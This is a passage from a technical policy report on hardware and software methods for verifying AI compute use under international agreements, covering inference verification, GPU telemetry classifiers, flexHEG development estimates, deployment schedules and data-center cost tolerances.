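where v is the verifier's token, c is the provider's, ℓ is the model's score, g is the noise and T is the temperature, which controls how random the output is. Rounding usually produces small values of d, while a different model or setting produces more large ones. The verifier averages d over many tokens and compares the result with honest runs.

Karvonen and colleagues tested three models with 8 to 30 billion parameters on A100 and H200 GPUs, generating about a million tokens in each of nine configurations per model. They measured detection by AUC, where 1 means perfect separation of honest and altered runs and 0.5 means no better than chance. Token-DiFR reached an AUC above 0.999 within 300 tokens when the model had been compressed to four bits per parameter. Detecting a subtler change, compression of the model's stored working data, typically took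 1,000 to 5,000 tokens.

The method was less reliable when the verifier had to accept honest results from different hardware. For the 30-billion-parameter model, natural differences between A100s and H200s were large enough to hide a change in sampling temperature from 1.0 to 1.1. With matching hardware and software, the method detected this change within a few thousand tokens. Inspectors should therefore record the operator's exact setup or keep similar machines.

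Token-DiFR adds no computation for the provider, which only has to share its random seed. The verifier has to run the model, but it can process the tokens of a finished answer in parallel, which is often three to five times as fast as generating them.

Another method compares the values a model computes internally. *TOPLOC* (2025) stores a compact fingerprint of these values, which a verifier can check by running the same model on the same text. Karvonen and colleagues' own version, Activation-DiFR, detected four-bit compression after two tokens. In one of the hardest tests, it needed 7.25 bytes of extra data per token, compared with 32 for TOPLOC. But a fingerprint shows only that the model could have processed the text, so a provider could write any answer, run the model on it and submit a fingerprint that passes the check.

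Cryptographic proofs could let an auditor check a computation without trusting the provider or repeating its work, but they are still very slow to produce. According to figures cited by Karvonen and colleagues, one proof system took 803 seconds to prove a single step of a 13-billion-parameter model, after 986 seconds of preparation. At that rate, a 2,000-token answer would take about 41 days. *IMMACULATE* (2026) reduces the computation by requiring proofs for only a random sample of requests. The auditor sends requests that look like any other user's and demands proofs after receiving the answers. Each proof concerns how far the answer departs from the declared model, so ordinary rounding differences do not cause a failure.

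### Exact recomputation

Karvonen and colleagues think exact reproduction is rarely achievable in practice, but Cankaya found that it usually works if the operator records the GPU model, the exact weights, how the work was divided among GPUs, the software versions and the batch size at each step. Both can be right, because a customer checking an outside provider often lacks this information, while a treaty could require it.

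With these conditions fixed, repeated runs on rented GPUs gave bit-for-bit identical results, except for some models whose weights had been compressed to integers. The software for those models added numbers in an unpredictable order. Moving from version 11.8 to 12.1 of the CUDA software changed a model's internal values by 1 to 5 percent.

Cankaya also wrote a program that reproduces a GPU's rounding on an ordinary CPU, so a verifier would not need the same GPU. In tests on individual parts of a 4-billion-parameter model, the program's results matched those of A100, L40, L40S and H100 GPUs. For one part, it correctly predicted all 71 million values compared. It also reproduced a complete pass through the model.

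The operator's extra work is small, since the only changing item in the record is usually the batch size, one number per step. Cankaya estimates the verifier's work for a model that uses 100 billion parameters per token. Checking 3,200 answers of 6,000 tokens each would take

2 × 10^11 × 3,200 × 6,000 ≈ 3.8 × 10^18 operations.

This would give a 96 percent chance of catching an operator that falsified 0.1 percent of its records. Doing it over a day would take about three large server CPUs, or about 30 with the tenfold slowdown that Cankaya expects from imitating a GPU.

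For 32,000 answers of 100,000 tokens each, Cankaya estimates 275 CPUs before this slowdown, assuming they run at full speed. At the 60 percent utilization used in the smaller estimate, the job would need about 460 CPUs, or 4,600 after the slowdown. This is well above the "tens to hundreds" suggested in the paper, but still affordable for a treaty covering large data centers.

Exact results can sometimes expose hidden work. If an operator secretly adds requests to a batch, the larger batch may change the rounding of the declared answers. However, batch size did not affect the results of processing prompts longer than about 4,000 tokens. It would also have no effect if the operator used software designed to give the same result at every batch size. A correct answer also can't show what the GPU did before or after producing it.

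### Classifying work from digital records

Classification requires much less disclosure than recomputation, for which the developer must declare its work and disclose the model to the verifier. Power monitors like those of Gargiulo and Kulp and Kimpson work from outside the chip. In *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry*, Rahman and Tajdari instead used nine readings that Nvidia GPUs already provide, including processor use, memory use, temperature and data transfers.

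They recorded these readings once per second during 1,404 runs, on hardware from a laptop chip to servers with eight B200s. The training runs included models with up to 70 billion parameters. The classifier was right about 98 percent of the time, but it misclassified 3.06 percent of other work as training. Across 100,000 GPUs running only inference, that would be about 3,060 false alarms at any time. Filtering out one-off alarms might not help much, because a harmless workload that resembles training once will probably do so again.

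Rahman and Tajdari also tested the classifier against 20 families of disguises over five rounds, improving both the disguises and the classifier each round. Once the classifier had learned from examples of a disguise, it detected that disguise every time. Its average detection rate for unfamiliar disguises was 92.2 percent, but this fell to between 43 and 87 percent when the attacker had studied an earlier version of the classifier. It detected disguised training across several GPUs at least 99.6 percent of the time.

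They expect energy use to remain a useful sign of training because training takes about three times as much energy per token as inference. But a small training job and a larger inference job could use the same total energy, so an inspector who sees only a GPU's total, and not how many tokens it processed, cannot tell which job it ran.

Collecting the readings did not noticeably slow the GPUs. Rahman and Tajdari cite a system called WAVE that distinguished types of inference with 87 to 93 percent accuracy, but it relied on a slow debugging tool that made the work take 13 to 54 times as long.

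To stop the GPU's owner from falsifying the readings, Rahman and Tajdari call for protected access to the counters, signed data that an attacker cannot replay, and a secure startup process for the monitoring software, but they did not build these protections. *Timing and Memory Telemetry on GPUs for AI Governance* (Saleh K., 2026) explores what an inspector could learn without trusting the computer or the GPU. The method measures how calculation and memory-access times change when other work competes for the chip. These changes reveal patterns of activity but do not identify a training run.

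Methods that monitor network traffic have been tested less. Rahman and Tajdari believe their classifier learned to recognize NVLink traffic typical of training, but none of its nine readings measures NVLink directly. Cankaya and colleagues propose a network tap that would cover only a data center's external links, not traffic between accelerators. Taps inside the data center could capture some of that traffic, but the published design does not include them.

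### Where the experiments ran

| Experiment | Hardware | Work tested | Main result | Extra work for the operator |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Srivastava and colleagues, 2024 | Three types of GPU | Training models with 23 and 117 million parameters | Exact replication | Higher-precision training and a record of rounding decisions |
| Karvonen and colleagues, 2025 | A100 and H200 | Inference with 8 to 30 billion parameters | Four-bit compression detected within 300 tokens | None for Token-DiFR |
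| Cankaya, 2026 | Four types of GPU, checked on a CPU | Inference with 4 billion parameters | Every compared value matched | Recording the setup and batch sizes |
| Rahman and Tajdari, 2026 | Nine types of GPU | Training with up to 70 billion parameters, inference and other work | 98.2% accuracy; 3.06% false positives | No noticeable slowdown |

All four are bench demonstrations that used ordinary computers or rented servers. None of them ran its checks on a guarantee processor or NIC.

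Rahman and Tajdari's classifier would probably be the easiest to move to a small processor like OpenTitan's. It uses 400 decision trees, so even at 50 comparisons per tree, each classification would take only 20,000 comparisons. The processor could handle that easily, although it might need extra memory. Recomputing whole answers would require storing the full model, so it is better suited to a separate verification center.

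The dynamic compute graph has been designed but not built. Petrie and Aarne suggest building a prototype with a programmable network card or an FPGA attached to a leading accelerator, leaving security for later. Such a prototype could show whether the attached device can read memory before the accelerator overwrites it, which none of the four experiments tested.

### Reinforcement learning and safety tests

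Petrie and Aarne leave harder checks to future research, such as whether a developer used reinforcement learning or ran an evaluation properly. None of the experiments above demonstrates either check.

In reinforcement learning, a model produces answers, receives scores for them and changes its weights to make high-scoring answers more likely. On the chip, this looks like inference followed by training. Rahman and Tajdari's classifier might detect the training, but it was not designed to distinguish reinforcement learning from other kinds of training. Their list of ordinary training runs has no separate category for it.

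A compute graph could help identify reinforcement learning by showing that a model was trained on its own answers and that scores for those answers affected the updates. But a developer could generate and score the answers in one data center and train on the best ones in another. Inspectors would then have to link the records from both, and the parties would have to decide whether this counts as reinforcement learning, a question of definition that better hardware cannot settle.

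Checking safety test results is closer to what the experiments have shown. Recomputation can confirm that a particular model gave particular answers to a list of questions, and hashes can show whether the developer later deployed the same model. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* suggests using a trusted data center to confirm reported test results. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* describes evaluations backed by hardware security features, but this also exists only as a design on paper.

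An accurate record of a test can show a good result only because the developer chose easy questions or made little effort to find dangerous abilities. The parties could partly address this by agreeing in advance on the questions, scoring rules and minimum effort, then checking that the developer followed them. A useful first demonstration would run an agreed test on an open model and let outsiders try to swap the model, change the answers or leave out bad results without being detected.

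## Estimates of years and cost to data-center deployment

Petrie and Aarne estimate that an organization outside the chip industry could turn pieces like these into a working flexHEG for $10 million to $100 million. In their April 2025 roadmap, they plan for a tamper-evident enclosure, a guarantee processor in the NIC and automated checks based on dynamic compute graphs. They estimate the work in person-years (one person working full-time for a year). The figures are their own judgement, and they expect the plan to change as engineers learn more.

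### Four projects and their person-years

| Project | Work | Person-years | Depends on |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tamper-evident enclosure | Adapt existing seals, locks and cameras to AI data centers | 2 to 10 | – |
| Guarantee processor | Analyse existing NICs | 2 to 4 | Enclosure |
| | Design an open-source processor block | 10 to 40 | Enclosure |
| Compute graph | Create a language for describing workloads and a way to check the descriptions | About 20 | Guarantee processor |
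| | Write tools that translate GPU programs into that language | About 4 | Guarantee processor |
| Automated checks | Basic rules, such as operation counts | 4 | Compute graph and guarantee processor |
| | Advanced rules, such as detecting reinforcement learning | 10 or more | Compute graph and guarantee processor |

A system with only basic checks would take 42 to 82 person-years. With advanced checks, the upper figure rises to 92 or more.

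Petrie and Aarne call the projects "mostly independent" even though each relies on the ones before it. Teams can start at the same time because early versions do not need to be secure. The compute-graph team could work on an ordinary programmable NIC, and the team writing the checks could practise on graphs from PyTorch. But if the first team found it could not read the accelerator's memory in time, the second might have to redo much of its work.

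The enclosure estimate is low because it covers only existing technology, which is expected to produce usable results in one to three years. The team would study how data centers guard and repair their machines, borrow methods from nuclear inspections and ideally let outsiders attack the result. Petrie and Aarne give tamper resistance a lower priority because they expect companies to develop it anyway to protect model weights. They give no estimate for the tamper-responsive enclosure needed to bind an openly hostile state.

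The estimate for the compute graph is the most doubtful. Petrie and Aarne say this project needs significant research, yet they give single numbers for it rather than ranges, while their estimate for adapting familiar seals and cameras has a fivefold range. If the compute graph took twice as long as expected, the upper total would rise from 92 to 116 person-years.

None of the totals include integration, which means combining the four results, running typical workloads on them and fixing what breaks. Petrie and Aarne give no person-year estimate for this work, although they consider integration at short notice their main uncertainty. They also leave out later security testing, user testing and technical standards.

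### What the work would cost

Assuming $300,000 per person-year for salary, benefits and overheads, 42 to 92 person-years would cost $12.6 million to $27.6 million. At $500,000, which may be closer to the cost of experienced chip designers, they would cost $21 million to $46 million. The bottom of the $10 million to $100 million budget therefore looks too low, since $10 million would cover 42 person-years at about $238,000 each and leave nothing for equipment.

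An NVL72 system for testing would cost at least $2.6 million. Its 72 accelerators can draw about 86 kilowatts, and Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI computing, estimates that IT hardware costs about $30 billion per gigawatt of server power. Four systems, some for development and some for attackers to break open, would cost more than $10 million, although a team could begin with single trays or rented machines. Manufacturing test chips would add to the cost. After salaries, a $100 million project would have at least $54 million left for equipment, manufacturing and integration, even at the higher labour price.

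Longview Philanthropy hoped that its proposed research organization would produce working flexHEGs in two to three years, starting with $2 million to $10 million. That schedule is compatible with the roadmap, since completing 42 person-years of work in that time would take 14 to 21 people, and 92 person-years would take 31 to 46. But at $300,000 per person-year, $10 million would pay for only about 33 person-years, so the organization would have to raise more money to finish even the smallest version. Longview also expected that major chipmakers might design and manufacture the flexHEGs deployed in data centers, so a working flexHEG could still be far from mass production.

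The roughly $5 million in recorded 2024 grants would pay for about 17 person-years at the same cost per person-year. The US defence project GUARD has a similar budget for pairing a single security component with a GPU. This suggests that a complete flexHEG would cost well above the bottom of the range. Narrower functions cost much less to develop, such as the location-checking firmware that Avellar and Grunewald priced at under $1 million.

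AI programming tools could reduce some of these costs. Petrie and colleagues hope they will make it cheaper to keep verification methods up to date as AI changes. The compute graph and automated checks, which account for 28 to 38 or more of the person-years, are mostly mathematics and software, so the tools would help most there. Faster programming would do less to shorten chip manufacturing, physical attack tests or negotiations with data-center operators.

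### Two schedules

Petrie and Aarne give separate schedules for retrofits and integrated hardware, but the two ranges measure different things.

| | Retrofit or firmware update | Hardware integrated into new accelerators |
|---|---|---|
| Estimate | 2 to 4 years | 3.7 to 7.9 years |
| Starting point | Presumably the start of the development project | The chipmaker begins active work |
| End point | Deployment | Older chips are no longer useful for leading AI development |
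| Main condition | Integration turns out to be straightforward | Computing capacity keeps growing quickly |

The longer range consists of 1 to 4 years to change all leading accelerator designs, plus 2.7 to 3.9 years for the new chips to displace the old ones. A retrofit's 2 to 4 years should therefore be compared with the 1 to 4 years before the first modified chips appear.

Petrie and Aarne call the design time a rough estimate. Nvidia does not publish its engineering schedules, but sources Petrie and Aarne mention say a major change takes three years from design to release. If the design took three years, the total would be 5.7 to 6.9 years. A one-year design time seems plausible only for a small change to a chip already in development, and the estimate requires every leading chipmaker to make the change.

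A retrofit could take longer than four years for reasons its developers do not control. Operators would have to accept a new NIC that their networks would depend on, and Nvidia might have to change the confidential-computing mode that blocks outside access to GPU memory. If work on the compute graph ran into serious problems, Petrie and Aarne would keep the same processor and enclosure but switch to automatic scanning. That could keep the project on schedule, but the device would be easier to fool.

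Neither schedule includes the time rival states would need to trust the design, so after two to four years engineers might have a device that satisfied its builders but not both the US and Chinese governments. Aarne and Petrie expect an international body to begin with a "better-than-nothing" standard based on existing technology. For a permanent standard, experts from each side would review every design choice, and the states might have to design a new enclosure together because hidden weaknesses in physical defences are hard to find afterwards. They would also have to oversee chip production. Aarne and Petrie believe a basic version could expand relatively quickly, but don't say how many years it would take.

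### How quickly old chips lose importance

The displacement estimate relies on data from Epoch AI, which found that the total computing power of Nvidia's AI chips had grown about 2.3 times per year since 2019. Suppose that all new chips include a flexHEG and the stock of older chips stays constant. If total computing power grows by a factor g each year, the older chips' share after t years is

share = 1 / g^t.

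With g = 2.3, the share falls to about 10 percent after 2.7 years and 4 percent after 3.9 years. Epoch AI's data on Nvidia's Volta generation fit this calculation well. Volta provided 93 percent of the installed computing power in the second quarter of 2020, when its successor, Ampere, first appeared. Its share was down to 9 percent three years later and 4 percent by early 2024.

Growth has not fallen below the assumed rate. Epoch AI estimates that the world's stock of AI computing power, counting chips from all makers, tripled in 2025. It also reports that quarterly additions have grown by a factor of about 2.5 per year since 2024. If that continues, the total stock will eventually grow at about the same rate. Epoch AI sees some signs of a slowdown, but they are not statistically significant and may reflect a lull between chip generations. Its *AI chips* also lists a November 2026 finding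 that computing capacity grew by a factor of 2.6 in a year.

The schedule is sensitive to this growth rate. The following table keeps the same 10 and 4 percent thresholds and 1 to 4 years of design work.

| Yearly growth in total computing power | Displacement | Total for integrated hardware |
|---|---|---|
| 3 times | 2.0 to 3.0 years | 3.0 to 7.0 years |
| 2.5 times | 2.5 to 3.5 years | 3.5 to 7.5 years |
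| 2.3 times (Petrie and Aarne) | 2.7 to 3.9 years | 3.7 to 7.9 years |
| 2 times | 3.2 to 4.7 years | 4.2 to 8.7 years |
| 1.5 times | 5.5 to 8.0 years | 6.5 to 12.0 years |

Petrie and Aarne doubt that rapid growth can continue past 2030, because AI would then use a significant fraction of the world's electricity. Financing could limit growth sooner. Epoch AI's *AI data centers* includes a June 2026 finding that capital spending by five large technology companies was on track to exceed their operating cash flow in the third quarter. However, Epoch AI's August case study of Anthropic concluded that financing was unlikely to be the immediate obstacle.

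Even with fast growth, the calculation holds only if every major chipmaker takes part. If 20 percent of new computing power comes from chips without a flexHEG, the unprotected share cannot fall below 20 percent. Changing only Nvidia's designs would not be enough, because Broadcom, which supplies Google's TPUs, shipped about 800,000 of them in the third quarter of 2026, which Epoch AI counts as equal to 2 million H100s. Countries that cannot buy the newest accelerators would also replace their old ones more slowly than the global average, which is one reason Petrie and Aarne value retrofits.

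The old chips could still do harm even as their share falls. At the end of 2024, Nvidia's Hopper chips could together perform about 3 × 10^21 operations per second at full speed. One percent of them, running at 40 percent of full speed, could complete a training run of 10^26 FLOP in about 96 days. Such a run may no longer produce a leading model by the early 2030s, but it would still reach a treaty limit set at 10^26 FLOP. Aarne and Petrie therefore want states to register older AI chips and prevent anyone from stockpiling them in secret.

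### What a large data center could afford

Developing a flexHEG is cheap compared with deploying one. Epoch AI estimated the capital cost of the New Carlisle data center, which Amazon built for Anthropic, at $35 billion. The site, then the largest known AI data center, has about 1.1 gigawatts of power capacity and the computing power of 700,000 H100s. Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI data centers* puts the cost of OpenAI's Stargate Abilene site at $32 billion.

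Applied to New Carlisle, the rough tolerances that Petrie and Aarne suggest for added costs would allow the following amounts.

| Circumstances | Tolerated increase | Whole site | Per H100 equivalent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | 1 to 2% | $350 million to $700 million | $500 to $1,000 |
| Required by regulation | 5% | $1.75 billion | $2,500 |
| High-level political support | 20% | $7 billion | $10,000 |

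These are guesses about what developers would accept, not measurements of what a flexHEG would cost. The upper end of the development budget, $100 million, is 0.3 percent of the price of this one site. Even the smallest tolerance would allow more than three times that amount for equipping the site.

The devices themselves may not be the largest expense. Epoch AI models a one-gigawatt data center filled with Nvidia GB200 NVL72 systems and puts its total cost at $8.5 million per megawatt per year, or $8.5 billion for the site. This includes the yearly share of its capital cost. Applying the tolerances to that amount allows $85 million to $170 million a year normally, $425 million under regulation and $1.7 billion with high-level support. Several effects of a flexHEG would use up that money:

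- **Slower training.** In Asad and Grunseid's test on eight B200s, confidential mode made the training steps of one model 13 percent longer. If the same slowdown applied to the whole site, it would lose about 11.5 percent of its computing time, worth about $980 million a year. Only high-level support would cover it.
- **Installation.** Stopping the site for a week to fit the devices would cost about $163 million in lost computing time, or 1.9 percent of one year's cost.
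- **Electricity.** Epoch AI's assumptions imply an electricity bill of about $590 million a year. A flexHEG that used 1 percent more power would add only about $6 million.
- **Repairs.** Adding eight spare accelerators to every 72, as in the earlier example, means buying 11 percent more of them. IT hardware makes up $30 billion of the $44 billion that Epoch AI estimates for a gigawatt of server power, so the spares could add up to 7.6 percent to the construction cost.
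- **Shorter hardware life.** If operators had to retire their IT equipment after three years because they could not repair sealed systems, Epoch AI's model gives a yearly cost of about $13 billion. That is more than 50 percent above the standard case and far beyond any of the tolerances.

Slowing training or preventing repairs could make a device unacceptable even if it costs only a few hundred dollars, and an expensive device that avoids both problems might be acceptable. Measuring these effects on a working rack would improve the cost estimates more than knowing the guarantee processor's exact price.

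Distrust between states could raise the cost further. Aarne and Petrie suggest that two rival blocs could each supply their own guarantee processor and enclosure, so that neither had to trust the other's parts. In their example, the overhead rises from 5 to 10 percent. At New Carlisle, that would be an increase from $1.75 billion to $3.5 billion, twice what Petrie and Aarne think developers would tolerate under regulation.

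### The 2027 target

Petrie and Aarne wanted flexHEGs ready for large-scale use by 2027 because companies planned enormous data-center construction between 2025 and 2030. They thought AI development after 2030 might still use the same hardware and infrastructure.

Integrated hardware will not be ready by that date. Epoch AI reports that Nvidia has already begun shipping its next-generation Rubin chips, so it is too late to redesign the accelerators that will fill many of 2027's new data centers. If chipmakers began work in January 2027, the first modified accelerators would appear between 2028 and 2031. Older chips would lose their importance between late 2030 and late 2034.

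A retrofit could have met the target only if a fully staffed project had started when the roadmap appeared and finished in the minimum two years, by April 2027. No public evidence suggests that this happened. The hardware work described above has produced bench demonstrations of separate parts, and there was still no public sign of Longview's research organization in July 2026. Unless an unpublished project is far ahead of the public ones, a full flexHEG cannot be deployed at large scale in 2027. On the roadmap's schedule, a project that started in January 2027 would finish between 2029 and 2031.

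Epoch AI reports that a large AI data center can go from empty land to operation in under two years. Even on the fastest flexHEG schedule, a data center started on the same day as the flexHEG project would open before the hardware was ready.

Weaker systems could arrive sooner. Petrie and colleagues describe an early version that combines existing confidential computing with a custom NIC and uses locks, seals, sensors and cameras for physical security. A few sites could perhaps test parts of it in 2027. This early version would give other states some additional confidence, but Petrie and colleagues warn that very strong physical security and sophisticated verification could take several years.

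The importance of the delay, like the displacement estimate, depends on how fast computing power grows. If it keeps growing 2.5 times per year, the chips installed by the end of 2027 will provide only about 6 percent of total computing power three years later, and flexHEG-equipped accelerators could still cover most new development. If growth slows sharply around 2030, the unprotected chips from the late 2020s will remain important for much longer. Retrofitting those chips would then be the main way to bring them under an agreement, and operators would have to interrupt working data centers to do it.
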